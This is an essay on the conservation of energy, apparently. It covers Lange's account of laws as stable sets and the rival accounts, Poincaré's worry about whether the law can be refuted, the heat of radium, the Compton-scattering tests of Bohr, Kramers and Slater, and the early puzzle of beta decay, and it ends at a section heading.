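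An accident can survive a supposition that a law doesn't, so it isn't quite right to say that laws survive more suppositions than accidents do. Imagine that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an insulator, the law that copper conducts would have failed, but the wires would still have been copper. Defining laws as the truths that survive every supposition consistent with the laws would be circular.

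Lange avoids the circle by testing whole sets of truths. Each set includes everything its members logically imply and excludes claims about which truths are laws. A set is stable if all its members would still have been true under every supposition consistent with the set, so the set itself determines which suppositions it is tested against.

A set that includes an accident is almost never stable. Suppose that in a certain car, pressing the pedal by an inch produces a certain acceleration. This might have been false with a different engine, so a stable set would also have to include a description of the engine. But the engine might have been different if the factory had been different, so the set would have to describe the factory too, and so on. The only stable set that includes an accident is the set of all truths, which is trivially stable because no false supposition is consistent with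 it. Lange proposes that the laws form the largest stable set short of that one.

There may be smaller stable sets among the laws, and a short proof shows that they must be nested. Suppose neither of two stable sets contained the other. Then the first would contain a truth $t$ that the second lacks, and the second would contain a truth $s$ that the first lacks. Now suppose at least one of $s$ and $t$ had been false, which is consistent with each set. Because the first set is stable, $t$ would still have been true, so $s$ would have been false. Because the second set is stable, $s$ would still have been true. These results contradict each other, so one set must contain the other.

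Lange treats each of these nested sets as a grade of necessity. Physicists already reason as if the law of motion has a higher grade than the force laws. Paul Ehrenfest, for example, kept Newton's second law fixed in 1917 when he showed that planets would have no stable orbits if gravity fell off with the cube of the distance. If energy conservation is a constraint, it belongs with the second law in a stable set that leaves out the force laws, but if it is a coincidence, it is only as necessary as the force laws that produce it.

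This gives room for things that the force laws rule out but the constraints allow. Lange's best example is a derivation by J. Willard Gibbs about two gases at the same temperature and pressure. Gas A has $N_A$ molecules in a volume $V_A$, and gas B has $N_B$ molecules in the neighbouring volume $V_B$. When they mix, the entropy rises by

$$\Delta S = N_A k \ln\frac{V_A+V_B}{V_A} + N_B k \ln\frac{V_A+V_B}{V_B}$$

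where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A change in entropy is the heat absorbed in a slow, reversible process divided by the temperature. To get such a process, the derivation imagines two sliding membranes, one that lets only gas A through and one that lets only gas B through. Each gas pushes back its own membrane until it fills the whole container.

For most pairs of gases, no material could form such membranes. Max Planck replied in 1891 that such a basic result "cannot depend on the arbitrary circumstance" of whether anyone has a suitable membrane. On Lange's reading, the derivation works because the laws of thermodynamics would have held whether or not the force laws allowed such membranes.

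### Laws about laws

A symmetry principle, such as time-shift symmetry, doesn't fit directly into these sets because it is a claim about the laws themselves. Wigner had a three-level hierarchy in mind, with events at the bottom, the laws that govern them in the middle, and symmetry principles at the top. Lange quotes his description of symmetry principles as "laws which the laws of nature have to obey".

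Lange calls a symmetry principle of this kind a meta-law, and contrasts it with a by-product, which holds only because each law happens to have the symmetry. He defines the difference by repeating the stability test with suppositions that may also concern which truths are laws. Meta-laws would still have held if the law of motion had been different, but conservation laws might not have, as in Wigner's imaginary world where forces produce velocity instead of acceleration.

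The full ranking, if physics turns out to contain constraints and meta-laws, looks like this:

| Kind of truth | Example | A change it would survive | A change it might not survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Every gold cube is smaller than a cubic mile | A different colour of shirt on a passer-by | A billionaire's wish for a larger cube |
| Force law | Coulomb's law | More charged bodies | A different set of force laws |
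| Constraint | Conservation of energy | An extra kind of force | A different law of motion |
| Meta-law | Time-shift symmetry | A different law of motion | A law that singles out one moment |

The ranking would show why a symmetry can explain a conservation law even though each follows from the other within the usual mathematics. The symmetry has a stronger necessity than the conservation law, whose necessity comes from the symmetry and the law of motion together.

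Sheldon Smith tried to refute this in 2008 with the oscillator that moves in two directions and has two different Lagrangians. Under the nonstandard Lagrangian, angular momentum is constant although the action has no rotational symmetry. Smith argued that the conservation law can therefore hold without the symmetry that is supposed to explain it. Shi replies that the example fails. If the two Lagrangians describe the same system, she argues, the squeeze symmetry is rotational symmetry in another form. If they describe different systems, the conserved quantity isn't angular momentum.

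A simpler reply is that both Lagrangians give the oscillator the same equations of motion, and rotation leaves those equations unchanged. Smith's example therefore counts against Lange only if the relevant symmetry is a symmetry of the action.

Shi's own objection depends on which symmetry Lange means. If he means the symmetry of the action, Noether's theorem and its converse tie it to the conservation law, so neither can survive a change that the other doesn't, and neither ranks above the other. If he means the symmetry of the equations of motion, it does survive in Wigner's world, but a conservation law doesn't follow from it. Shi also gives an example, from the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, in which the conservation law holds without the symmetry. In Chen's theory, a law fixes the quantum state of the universe at its beginning. The laws therefore single out a moment and lack time-shift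 symmetry, yet energy conservation holds to the same extent as in ordinary quantum mechanics.

Lange can answer that the symmetry was never meant to be sufficient on its own, since he always combines it with a law of motion. But the ball that slows down in a thick liquid shows that this combination isn't enough either, so Lange also assumes that every fundamental force comes from a potential. The argument then works in simple mechanics, because if a force is the same at all times, its potential can be chosen to be the same at all times too.

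This makes the argument depend less on the symmetry and more on the assumption about potentials. If every force comes from a potential only by coincidence, then energy conservation is a coincidence too, however secure the symmetry is. Someone who holds that energy conservation is a constraint would have to show that any new force must also come from a potential, and time-shift symmetry alone doesn't show this.

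### Three rival accounts

Essentialists hold that laws come from the natures of things. Alexander Bird argues that electric charge is simply a power to exert and be subject to certain forces, so nothing could have charge and behave otherwise. Brian Ellis has a similar view of natural kinds. Lange objects that essentialists can't treat conservation laws as constraints, because on their view the force laws already have the strongest kind of necessity, and a conservation law can't be more necessary than that.

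Bird largely accepts this consequence. In a passage that Lange quotes, he asks, "How does a system know that energy should be conserved?", and he looks for the answer in the powers at work in the system. He suggests that symmetries and conservation laws may turn out to be features of how physicists represent the world. Ellis instead treats the whole world as the only member of a natural kind, with conservation as part of its nature. Lange replies that a world with extra forces would then belong to a different kind, and might or might not conserve energy.

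Lange fairly complains that philosophers shouldn't settle an open question in physics, but this doesn't show that essentialism is false. He even sketches a version of it that would make conservation very secure. In this version, the natures of charge, mass and the other known properties make their bearers immune to every unknown kind of force, so no such force could disturb the energy of ordinary matter. But this immunity is a further assumption, which Lange offers only as a way to defend Bird.

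Hicks (2018), in *What Everyone Should Say About Symmetries*, defends a Humean view, on which laws are the statements that best summarise what happens, combining simplicity with as much information as possible, and don't govern anything. Hicks's main objection to Lange is that symmetries are also statements of this kind. They describe the world, not other laws, so they are not meta-laws. They tell us, for example, that two isolated systems behave alike if they differ only in where or when they are. Galileo didn't know the correct laws of mechanics, but he could see that events in a ship's cabin look the same whether the ship is at rest or moving steadily.

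Hicks thinks symmetries are resilient because they are useful. When we reason about an imaginary situation, we add the supposition to our beliefs and change the rest as little as possible. Giving up a symmetry would mean giving up many other beliefs, so we keep it even while we imagine different force laws. Hicks agrees with Lange that symmetries explain conservation laws, but denies that they do so by governing those laws. He thinks symmetries describe the structure of space and time, which is more basic than a derived quantity such as energy.

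Hicks also worries that Lange gives us only intuition for telling a meta-law from a by-product. Lange treats truths about what would have happened as basic, so he can't point to anything deeper that makes them true. This is a serious gap if we want to use the distinction. Hicks's account gives us good reason to keep assuming a symmetry until evidence counts against it, but no guarantee that the symmetry holds. If an unknown force broke it, the symmetry would turn out never to have been part of the best summary.

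Andersen (2017), in *A pragmatist challenge to constraint laws*, accepts that constraints and coincidences work differently in explanations but denies that a law is really one or the other. She compares the question to the Necker cube, a line drawing that we can see as a box coming out of the page or going into it. The same conservation law can be a premise that limits the forces in one theoretical setting and a consequence of the forces in another. She also thinks the comparison with sentencing fails at the crucial point, because we can look up a minimum sentence in the statute book, but physicists have no separate source in which to check whether a law is a constraint or a coincidence. Evidence bears on a whole network of laws and mathematics at once.

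Hirèche, Linnemann and Michels (2023), in *Are all laws of nature created equal?*, give an example that supports her. Let $U$ be the operation that carries the state of a system forward in time, and let $T$ be a symmetry operation such as a rotation. One way to state the symmetry is

$$UT = TU$$

which says that rotating first and waiting afterwards gives the same result as waiting first and rotating afterwards. Here both operations act on states, so the symmetry looks like a partner of the law of motion. The same equation can be written as

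$$U = T^{-1}UT$$

Now $T$ seems to act on the law itself and leave it unchanged, as a meta-law should. The physics hasn't changed, so the apparent difference in rank depends on the notation.

Andersen is probably right that no experiment can test the label "constraint" by itself. But someone worried about an unknown force wants to know whether it conserves energy, and changing the theoretical setting can't alter the answer. The choice between Andersen's two roles affects how we explain known forces, but it doesn't determine how an undiscovered one will behave.

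### Exceptionless laws and unknown forces

A conservation law can be exceptionless without being a constraint. If each force in nature conserves energy for its own reason, then energy conservation has no exceptions but is a coincidence. On Lange's account it is still a law, because it follows from the force laws and the fact that there are no other forces. Anyone with a complete list of forces could rely on it as safely as on a constraint.

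Lange claims that if there had been some further force, it too would have conserved energy. To be a constraint, energy conservation has to hold only under that general supposition. It doesn't have to hold if we suppose a force that creates energy, since such a force would violate it by definition. Calling a law a constraint is therefore a claim about which forces are possible, and that claim can be wrong.

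The distinction matters when the list of forces may be incomplete, because it affects whether the known forces are evidence about an unknown one. Lange compares this to a street where every family he has checked has two children. If he thinks this could only be an accident, those families give him no evidence about the one in the corner house. Similarly, the fact that electricity and gravity conserve energy is evidence about a new force only if energy conservation might be a constraint. Physicists at the start of the twentieth century were reluctant to think that radioactivity violated the law, although they had no good theory of the forces involved. Lange takes this as a sign that they didn't regard the law as a mere coincidence.

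How confident someone should be that a new kind of force conserves energy depends heavily on how probable they initially thought it was that energy conservation is a constraint. Suppose each kind of force would independently have a 50 percent chance of conserving energy if conservation were not a constraint. Someone who gives even odds to a constraint, and then finds that four kinds of force all conserve energy, should be 97 percent confident that a fifth does too. Someone who began with a 1 percent chance of a constraint should be only 57 percent confident. Someone who ruled out a constraint from the beginning should stay at 50 percent, however many forces are found to conserve energy. Lange doesn't argue that such agreement among forces is unlikely to be a coincidence.

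History gives some reason for caution about high starting odds. In lectures at Kiel in 1884, Heinrich Hertz noted that gravity, the electric force and the magnetic force between currents all weaken with the square of the distance, and said that nobody had ever thought this a coincidence. He explained it by a deeper constraint, that every force acts through a field at the place where it is felt. He thought this required an inverse-square law in three-dimensional space. Lange points out that the argument also allows some other force laws, and that not all the forces now thought fundamental follow an inverse-square law. Physicists made a similar mistake when they expected the weak nuclear force to share the mirror symmetry of the other forces.

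Both cases extrapolated from a few known forces to one that nobody had tested. Energy conservation has a better record because it has passed tests on forces that were unknown when physicists first stated it. Each of those predictions could have failed, and its success counts for more than another test of a familiar force. A derivation from a symmetry adds support only if its other premises, such as that every force has a potential, are also likely to hold for the new force.

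A more direct kind of evidence doesn't depend on whether the law is a constraint. When an experimenter measures all the energy that enters and leaves a sealed box, every force acting on its contents affects the result, including any that nobody has discovered. If the energy balances, no unknown force created or destroyed a detectable net amount of it in that box. This isn't evidence about forces that might have existed but don't. It extends to other boxes only if they hold similar matter under similar conditions, and only to the precision of the original measurement.

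## New forms of energy and whether the law can be refuted

The energy accounts for a sealed box may balance because the energy stayed constant, or because somebody noticed a shortfall and added a new form of energy to cover it. Physicists have added several forms since the 1840s, including heat, the energy of fields and the energy inside atoms. If they may always add another, no experiment can refute the law, and it is unclear what the law rules out.

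### Feynman's blocks

Feynman explained energy conservation with a story about a boy who has 28 indestructible blocks, which his mother counts every evening. One day she finds only 27, but the missing one is under the rug. Another day she finds 26 because two went out of the window, and later she finds 30 because a friend left some of his own. So far she can explain every count by searching the room and tracking which blocks enter and leave it.

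Then the boy refuses to let her open his toy box. She knows that a block weighs 3 ounces and that the box weighed 16 ounces when all 28 blocks were in sight, so she can work out how many are inside. When he starts throwing blocks into dirty bathwater, she uses the water level, which began at 6 inches and rises by a quarter of an inch for each block. Her formula becomes

$$N_{\text{seen}} + \frac{\text{weight of box} - 16\ \text{oz}}{3\ \text{oz}} + \frac{\text{height of water} - 6\ \text{in}}{\tfrac14\ \text{in}} = 28$$

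If she sees 20 blocks, the box weighs 31 ounces and the water stands at 6¾ inches, then the three terms are 20, 5 and 3.

She added each term because the count fell short, and a sceptic would object to that. But she couldn't add any term she liked, because she knew the weight of a block beforehand. If the boy moves two blocks from the box to the bath, the box has to become 6 ounces lighter and the water has to rise half an inch. In a variant of the story in the University of Toronto's *The Concept of Energy*, the parents suspect that Hobbes has swallowed a block and weigh him to find out. If his weight hadn't changed, they would have had to look for the block elsewhere.

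Feynman warns that his comparison of energy to a child's blocks fails in one respect, because there are no blocks of energy to count. Physicists have only the terms that add up to the total, each with its own formula, so whether the law can be refuted depends on how they arrive at the formulas.

### Heat, height and light

Potential energy is the simplest case. Like the mass on a spring, a stone thrown upward loses its kinetic energy and then regains it. Potential energy accounts for the missing energy, and its value depends only on the stone's height.

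Friction is a harder case for energy conservation, because the lost motion doesn't come back. The law counts the missing energy as heat. The engineer John Lienhard gives the example of a cannon, which gets hotter if the gunner fires it without a ball, because no ball carries energy away. In the 1840s, the English physicist James Joule measured how much work it takes to produce one calorie, the heat that warms a gram of water by one degree Celsius. In modern units, he found about 4.5 joules using an electric generator, 4.1 forcing water through narrow tubes and 4.3 compressing air. His best experiment, in which falling weights turned a paddle wheel in water, gave 4.15 in 1850. The modern value is 4.19. If heat were only a name for whatever energy had gone missing, there would be no reason for such different methods to give nearly the same number.

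Hermann von Helmholtz gave the general argument for energy conservation in 1847. If all forces act between pairs of particles, along the line joining them and with a strength that depends only on distance, then kinetic plus potential energy stays constant. Helmholtz treated heat as the kinetic and potential energy of a body's small, hidden parts, so in his view it was not a new form of energy.

Physicists also had to count light as a separate form of energy. In *The Theories of Modern Physics*, the French mathematician Henri Poincaré remarked that light from a distant star travels for years after leaving the star and before reaching Earth, so it must be somewhere in the meantime. Physicists of his time placed it in the ether, a medium they believed filled all space. They later abandoned the ether but still attribute energy to light, which they now calculate from the strength of its electric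 and magnetic fields. In full sunlight near the Earth, this energy is about 4.5 millionths of a joule per cubic metre.

### The heat of radium

Henri Becquerel discovered in 1896 that uranium emits penetrating rays without any apparent supply of energy. According to Europhysics News (1996), he remarked in November of that year that nobody yet knew where the energy came from, and the following April he found that the rays had not weakened in a year. But the amounts of energy were tiny, and few people worried about the conservation law until Pierre Curie and Albert Laborde measured the heat from radium in 1903.

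In his Nobel lecture, *Radioactive substances, especially radium*, Curie (1905) reported that a gram of radium gives off about 100 calories of heat per hour. At that rate, it gives off as much heat every three days as a gram of coal does when burned, and the radium is still there afterwards. *Recent research on radioactivity* (Curie, 1904) gave a lower figure of 80 calories, enough to melt the radium's own weight of ice every hour.

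The effect was easy to reproduce. Curie put 0.7 grams of radium bromide in one vacuum flask and an inactive salt in another, and an ordinary thermometer read 3 degrees higher in the first. Using an ice calorimeter, he measured a steady supply of heat that stopped when he took the radium out. He and James Dewar also lowered radium bromide into liquid hydrogen, at −252 °C, where it boiled off 73 cubic centimetres of gas a minute. That works out at roughly 100 calories per hour for each gram of radium, which agreed fairly well with the calorimeter result. The radium kept giving off heat even in this extreme cold, which stops most chemical reactions.

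The Spectator (1903) reported that radium emits heat "without combustion, without chemical change of any kind". The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* that year described radioactivity as a new source of energy "of puzzling origin". Pierre Curie thought the results might change ideas about the conservation of matter and energy.

Pierre Curie's Nobel lecture discusses two explanations of radium's heat that Marie Curie had published in 1899 and 1900. Space might be full of very penetrating radiation that only certain substances can capture, and radium might be releasing that energy as heat. Or radium might be releasing its own stored energy as it slowly changes into something else. The heat was far too great for a chemical reaction, so in the second explanation the atoms themselves would have to change.

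Both explanations preserve the law, but only the second accounted for the disappearance of polonium, which loses half its activity in 140 days, and for the helium that William Ramsay and Frederick Soddy had found coming from radium. It also explains why, in Curie's measurements, freshly prepared radium salt gives off little heat at first and the heat then rises towards a limit over about a month. Radium produces a radioactive gas, now called radon, half of which decays in about four days. The gas and its decay products supply most of the heat, and they take about a month to build up. Finally, the second explanation requires radium to run down, which it does by only about 0.04 percent a year, too slowly for anyone to have noticed in 1905.

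If radioactive substances got their energy by capturing radiation, they should weaken where something blocks it. Julius Elster and Hans Geitel had already taken uranium down a deep mine and found no weakening. A defender of this explanation could answer that the radiation also passes through rock. But a radiation that passes through everything except radium, and that nobody can detect in any other way, could explain any amount of heat from any substance.

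### Poincaré's argument

*Science and Hypothesis* (1902), which includes Poincaré's remark about starlight, also contains a general version of this worry. Poincaré begins with a case where the law has a clear meaning. When the forces between bodies depend only on the distances between them, the quantity $T+U$ stays constant. The kinetic part $T$ is proportional to the squares of the speeds, and the potential part $U$ doesn't depend on the speeds. Any function of $T+U$, such as its square, is also constant. But only $T+U$ itself splits into two parts of this kind, apart from a change of units or zero point, so there is no doubt about which constant to call energy.

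With heat, chemistry and electricity included, the law becomes

$$T + U + Q = \text{constant}$$

where $Q$ is the internal energy of the bodies. Now the parts no longer separate cleanly. The energy of two charged bodies depends on their charges, which belong to their internal state, and also on their positions. If they move, it depends on their speeds as well. Without a clean split, Poincaré sees nothing to single out $T+U+Q$ from all its functions. The general law shrinks to "There is something which remains constant."

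He argues that even that much is trivial if the world is deterministic. Suppose that $n$ numbers describe the world's state and that their present values determine how fast each one changes. It follows mathematically that $n-1$ independent combinations of them never change, whatever the laws are.

The ball that slows down in a thick liquid shows that such a constant may mean little. Two numbers describe the ball, its position $x$ and its speed $v$, so there should be one constant. That constant is $mv+\gamma x$, where $m$ is the mass and $\gamma$ measures the drag. For a one-kilogram ball that starts at 2 metres per second, with $\gamma$ at 0.5 kilograms per second, this quantity stays at 2 while the ball loses all its kinetic energy and comes to rest 4 metres away.

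This example also suggests a reply. The constant $mv+\gamma x$ applies only to one ball in one liquid, and it can't be used to work out how much the liquid warms up, whereas energy carries over from one system to another. Suppose one flywheel has 10 joules and another has 20, and the first passes 5 joules to the second. The sum of their energies is 30 before and after, but the sum of the squares rises from 500 to 650. The square of the total is constant, as Poincaré says, but it isn't a sum of amounts that the flywheels have separately. Requiring the energies of separate systems to add up therefore distinguishes energy from functions of energy, even where $T$, $U$ and $Q$ overlap. Noether's theorem later provided another way to identify energy, by linking it to time-shift symmetry.

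Poincaré also thought the law had content. In *The Theories of Modern Physics*, he says that it asserts a real relation between the things we call energy, and could therefore be false. In his view, no experiment would contradict it directly, but if physicists stretched it too far, it would stop predicting new phenomena correctly, and they would then have experimental grounds for rejecting it. The captured-radiation hypothesis fails this test because it is compatible with any reading on Curie's thermometer and so predicts none.

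### What a new form of energy must satisfy

Poincaré's test is sound but slow, since it may take decades to learn that an idea is useless. Physicists can impose further requirements on a new form of energy from the start.

It has to be a function of the system's state. If the system goes through any series of changes and returns to exactly the same state, its energy must return to the same value:

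$$\oint dE = 0$$

Equivalently, the energy difference between two states must be the same by every route. Poincaré states this condition when he discusses limited systems. Heating a kilogram of water by one degree takes 4,190 joules, whether the energy comes from a paddle, an electric current or a flame. If stirring took only 4,000 joules, someone could stir the water warm, let it cool to its starting temperature, and collect 190 joules more than they put in each time. Joule's results from different methods agreed, but they could have disagreed, so comparing them tested conservation itself.

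The new form of energy must also show up in some measurement other than the shortfall it explains. Nuclear energy passes this test. In 1932, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton fired protons at lithium, and each nucleus they split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy. The two helium nuclei produced have less mass than the original lithium nucleus and proton combined. By Einstein's relation $E=mc^2$, the missing mass corresponds to about the same amount of energy, and physicists can measure the masses without using the energy balance.

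Some forms of energy do not meet these conditions immediately. Physicists relied on the neutrino to balance the energy of beta decay long before anyone detected one, and the energy of the gravitational field is still disputed because it has no agreed value at each point.

### An observation that would count against the law

The clearest evidence against energy conservation would be a machine that does net work on every cycle, with no energy flowing in and no internal source running down. A machine that made energy vanish on every cycle would be equally strong evidence. Poincaré notes that the impossibility of perpetual motion implies conservation only for reversible processes, because a world where friction destroyed energy would have no perpetual motion machines either.

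It is hard to show that a machine gives out energy without running down. In 1903 radium seemed to do this, since it gave off heat for months without apparent change. One experiment will rarely exclude a hidden store of energy, but later physics limits how long a hidden store can remain a plausible explanation, because a machine that gives out energy $E$ from its own store must become lighter by $E/c^2$. A good balance can detect a loss of one microgram from a kilogram, which corresponds to 90 million joules. A sealed one-kilogram machine that delivered 100 watts for a month would give out about 260 million joules and should lose almost 3 micrograms. If it lost nothing, the energy would have to come from outside, and experimenters could shield the machine, move it, or look for a matching loss nearby.

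Someone defending the law could still propose a store of energy without mass, or an inflow of energy that no shield stops, but each such proposal would conflict with other well-tested physics or make no predictions. So the law is hard to refute with a single experiment, as Poincaré saw, but a series of experiments could leave no credible way to defend it. He went too far in saying that the law can no longer be verified, because every independent measurement of a form of energy is a new test of whether the total is conserved.

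A different problem is that anyone who uses the law to limit what a system can do may not know all of the system's energy stores. A chemist in 1890 estimating the most heat that a gram of some unfamiliar salt could ever give off would have considered only chemical reactions. For radium bromide, the estimate would have been too low by a factor of more than 100,000. Energy was conserved, but the chemist's list of energy stores was incomplete. Einstein's relation gives an upper limit without such a list, but for one gram of anything that limit is 90 trillion joules, about the energy of a large atomic bomb.

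## Beta decay and light scattering: proposals to give up energy conservation

Some leading physicists have thought that evidence could count against the conservation of energy, although Poincaré thought that no experiment could directly contradict it. In 1924 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr and two younger colleagues, Hendrik Kramers and John Slater, proposed a theory in which single atoms routinely violate the law and only large numbers of atoms obey it. Two experiments refuted the theory within about a year. Bohr later made a similar proposal about radioactivity, and in 1936 another experiment persuaded Paul Dirac, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, that the law might have to be abandoned.

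### Conservation only on average

The proposal of 1924 grew out of a conflict over light. Light interferes as waves do, and the energy of a wave changes smoothly. But an atom, according to the quantum theory of the time, can have only certain fixed energies. When it drops from energy $E_1$ to $E_2$, it emits light of frequency $\nu$, given by

$$h\nu = E_1 - E_2$$

where $h$ is Planck's constant. Slater described the dilemma in a paper quoted in *On the verge of Umdeutung in Minnesota*. The atom's energy changes by jumps and the energy of the light changes continuously, so their sum can't stay constant throughout.

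One solution is to give up the continuous wave. Albert Einstein had suggested in 1905 that light consists of packets, now called photons, each with energy $h\nu$. An atom that jumps then gains or loses exactly one photon's energy. Bohr, Kramers and Slater (1924), in *The Quantum Theory of Radiation*, rejected this because physicists determine the frequency $\nu$ from interference experiments, which seem to require waves. They kept both the waves and the jumps, and gave up the requirement that total energy stay constant.

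In their theory, every atom continuously sends out "virtual" waves at the frequencies of all the jumps it could make. *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized* (2023) describes these waves as carrying "no energy but only an inducement to change state". When they reach a second atom, they affect the probability that it will jump, but whether it jumps doesn't depend on whether the first atom has. An atom may therefore gain energy that no other atom has lost, or lose energy that no other atom gains. Slater originally wanted to pair the jumps, but Kramers argued that the idea of virtual waves made the jumps more independent.

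Energy still balances on average because the atoms that receive the waves send out virtual waves that interfere with the incoming ones. If most of these atoms are in a state that can absorb energy, the interference weakens the waves, so atoms further along the waves' path are less likely to jump.

The remaining mismatch would have been far too small to notice in ordinary experiments. Suppose the atoms in a lamp make on average $10^{20}$ downward jumps a second, and the atoms in the walls make as many upward jumps on average. If all the jumps are independent, the two totals for a given second will typically differ by about $\sqrt{2\times10^{20}}$, or 14 billion jumps, which is one part in seven billion.

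Bohr and colleagues gave up momentum conservation for single atoms in the same way as energy conservation. They kept both laws for collisions between atoms at close range, where experiments already supported them. They wrote that no existing evidence could test their idea for light passing between distant atoms.

### Counters and cloud tracks

The American physicist Arthur Compton had recently discovered an effect that made a test possible. When X-rays scatter from the electrons in a light element such as carbon, some of them come out with a longer wavelength. Compton explained this as a collision between a photon and an electron. He assumed that each collision conserves both energy and momentum, and found that the wavelength should grow by

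$$\delta\lambda = \frac{h}{mc}\,(1-\cos\varphi)$$

where $m$ is the electron's mass, $c$ is the speed of light and $\varphi$ is the angle through which the photon turns. The electron should recoil on the other side of the beam at an angle $\theta$, given by

$$\cot\theta = (1+\alpha)\tan\frac{\varphi}{2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{h\nu}{mc^2}$$

For example, an X-ray photon with a wavelength of 0.071 nanometres has an energy of about 17,500 electronvolts. If an electron scatters it through 90 degrees, its wavelength grows to 0.0734 nanometres and it loses about 580 electronvolts. The electron recoils with this energy at 44 degrees to the photon's original direction.

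The theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater could also account for the longer wavelength, by supposing that the virtual waves scatter as if from a moving source and that an electron occasionally gets a sudden push. Compton acknowledged this in his report to the 1927 Solvay Conference, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels. *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads* reprints the report. He objected that their theory could not have predicted these results, because his formulas come from applying the conservation laws to each collision. The two theories agreed for large numbers of collisions, so deciding between them required observing single collisions.

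Walther Bothe and Hans Geiger carried out this test in Berlin. According to the Einstein Papers Project, the idea for it probably arose around the time of a May 1924 talk in which Einstein criticised the new theory. *Walther Bothe and Bruno Rossi* (Bonolis 2011) describes the apparatus. An X-ray beam passed through hydrogen between two counters. One counter registered recoil electrons. A thin metal foil kept these electrons out of the other counter but let scattered X-rays through. Some of these X-rays knocked loose an electron there, which the counter could register. A moving photographic film recorded both signals side by side. Bothe and Geiger counted two signals as a coincidence if they came within a thousandth of a second of each other.

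If Compton was right, every recoil electron comes with a scattered photon, so the counters should often respond together, though not every time, because the second counter missed most of the photons. Bothe and Geiger could estimate the expected number of coincidences from the layout of the apparatus and the sensitivity of the counters. On the rival theory, the virtual waves scatter continuously but electrons recoil only occasionally, so the counters should respond together only by chance.

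Maier reports in *Particle Billiards, Captured on Film* that Bothe and Geiger's work took almost a year and more than three kilometres of film. They found 66 coincidences in just over five hours of observation. They calculated that if the theory of Bohr, Kramers and Slater were correct, the chance of finding so many would be only one in 400,000.

This experiment tested timing but didn't measure the energy each electron received. Compton and Alfred Simon tested the directions, using a cloud chamber, in which a charged particle leaves a visible trail of droplets. A recoil electron leaves a short track, while the scattered photon leaves none but sometimes knocks loose a second electron. A line from the start of the first track to the start of the second shows which way the photon went. Compton's formula links that direction to the direction of the recoil. If scattered X-rays spread out as waves,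 the second electron could appear anywhere.

Compton and Simon took 850 photographs in their final series, and 38 of them showed both kinds of track. In 18 of these, the photon's direction was within 20 degrees of the prediction. The other 20 were scattered at random, which is roughly what Compton expected from stray X-rays. He put the probability of so many matches by chance at about one in 250. This was much weaker evidence than the counters provided, but the experiment tested the conservation of momentum as well as energy, and its likely errors were different. For instance, a spark in the X-ray equipment could set off two counters at once but couldn't line up tracks in a cloud chamber. Compton noted that an experimenter could check for false coincidences by blocking the X-rays with a sheet of lead and leaving everything else running.

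Bothe soon ruled out another defence of the theory. He placed a counter on each side of a thin copper foil emitting weak X-rays. A photon can go only one way, so on Compton's view the counters should not respond together, and they didn't. The theory could explain this if all the copper atoms emitted virtual waves continuously, making the counters respond at unrelated moments, but it would then be hard to explain why a single atom hit by X-rays often ejects two electrons at once. The second electron seems to be ejected by radiation that the atom emits after losing the first. If only atoms that have just lost an electron emit the waves, the double emission makes sense, but Bothe's counters should sometimes have responded together. Compton argues in *Quantum Theory at the Crossroads* that neither version of the theory fits both results.

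Bohr gave up the theory. At the same conference he said that the experiments had shown that the conservation laws hold for individual processes. Most physicists were relieved, according to *Matrix Mechanics Mis-Prized*. The Austrian physicist Wolfgang Pauli, who had called the theory the "Copenhagen putsch", suggested that Bohr's institute fly its flag at half mast on every anniversary of the paper.

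The result also separated two ideas that the theory had combined. Jordan (1927), in *Philosophical Foundations of Quantum Theory*, pointed out that a theory can give only the probabilities of jumps without implying that the jumps are independent of one another. Quantum mechanics doesn't predict when a photon will hit an electron or in which direction it will bounce, but the electron gains whatever energy and momentum the photon loses. Single events can therefore happen by chance and still obey conservation exactly, although some physicists now have other doubts about conservation in single quantum measurements.

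### The missing energy in beta decay

In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron and turns into the nucleus of another element. Physicists at first thought that nothing else came out. If so, the conservation laws would allow the electron only one possible energy. If the original nucleus is at rest, the electron and the new nucleus must fly apart with equal and opposite momenta, and only one division of the energy allows this. The electron takes almost all the energy because the nucleus is hundreds of thousands of times heavier.

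Experiments at first seemed to confirm that beta rays had a single energy. Franklin, in *The Prehistory of the Neutrino*, describes how Heinrich Schmidt found that the number of electrons passing through metal foil falls exponentially with the foil's thickness. Physicists took exponential absorption as a sign that the electrons all started with the same energy, largely because they already believed that beta rays had a single energy. But when William Wilson tested electrons of a single speed, he found that their number fell linearly with thickness, and that a mixture of speeds produced the exponential curve.

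James Chadwick then used a counter to measure the electrons' energies in 1914. He wrote to Ernest Rutherford that he couldn't find "the ghost of a line", meaning a group of electrons with a single energy. He eventually found a few lines, but most of the electrons had energies spread over a continuous range.

Lise Meitner, a physicist in Berlin, thought it unlikely that a nucleus with fixed energy levels could emit electrons with a continuous range of energies. She argued that the electrons all leave the nucleus with the same energy and that many then lose some of it, for example by hitting other electrons in the atom or giving off gamma rays. In Britain, Charles Ellis and William Wooster replied that radium E, now called bismuth-210, emits electrons with a continuous range of energies but no gamma rays. If collisions caused the spread, each decay should release several electrons, but experiments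 had found only one per decay.

Ellis and Wooster saw that measuring heat could settle the matter. In a calorimeter thick enough to stop every electron, any energy an electron loses on its way out of the source still turns into heat. The average heat per decay should then equal the full energy with which each electron started, no matter how the electrons lost it.

Their 1927 paper, *The average energy of disintegration of radium E*, reports electron energies from below 0.04 million electronvolts (MeV) up to 1.05 MeV, most commonly near 0.3 MeV. Franklin put the average at 0.39 MeV. On Meitner's view, every electron started with at least the highest energy seen, so the heat should be at least 1.05 MeV per decay. If the electrons left the nucleus with different energies, the heat should match the average of 0.39 MeV. A source with ten billion decays a second would produce about 1.7 milliwatts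 in the first case and 0.6 in the second.

*Relative-Velocity-Dependent Weber-type Models in Electromagnetism* (2008) gives Ellis and Wooster's measurement as 0.344 MeV. Meitner doubted the result and repeated the experiment with Wilhelm Orthmann and a better calorimeter. They found 0.337 ± 0.020 MeV, according to *Gamow-Teller Decay of the T=1 54Ni* (2010). Both figures are somewhat below the average from the spectrum and far below 1.05 MeV. Ellis and Wooster had not ruled out that gamma rays were escaping from their calorimeter, and *James Chadwick* (2020) credits Meitner and Orthmann with a stronger conclusion on this point.

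Identical nuclei therefore seemed to release different amounts of energy. Hidden differences between the nuclei didn't explain this. Radium E turns into polonium, and polonium nuclei emit alpha particles of a single energy, so they show no sign of having started with different amounts of energy.

### Bohr's second proposal and Pauli's particle

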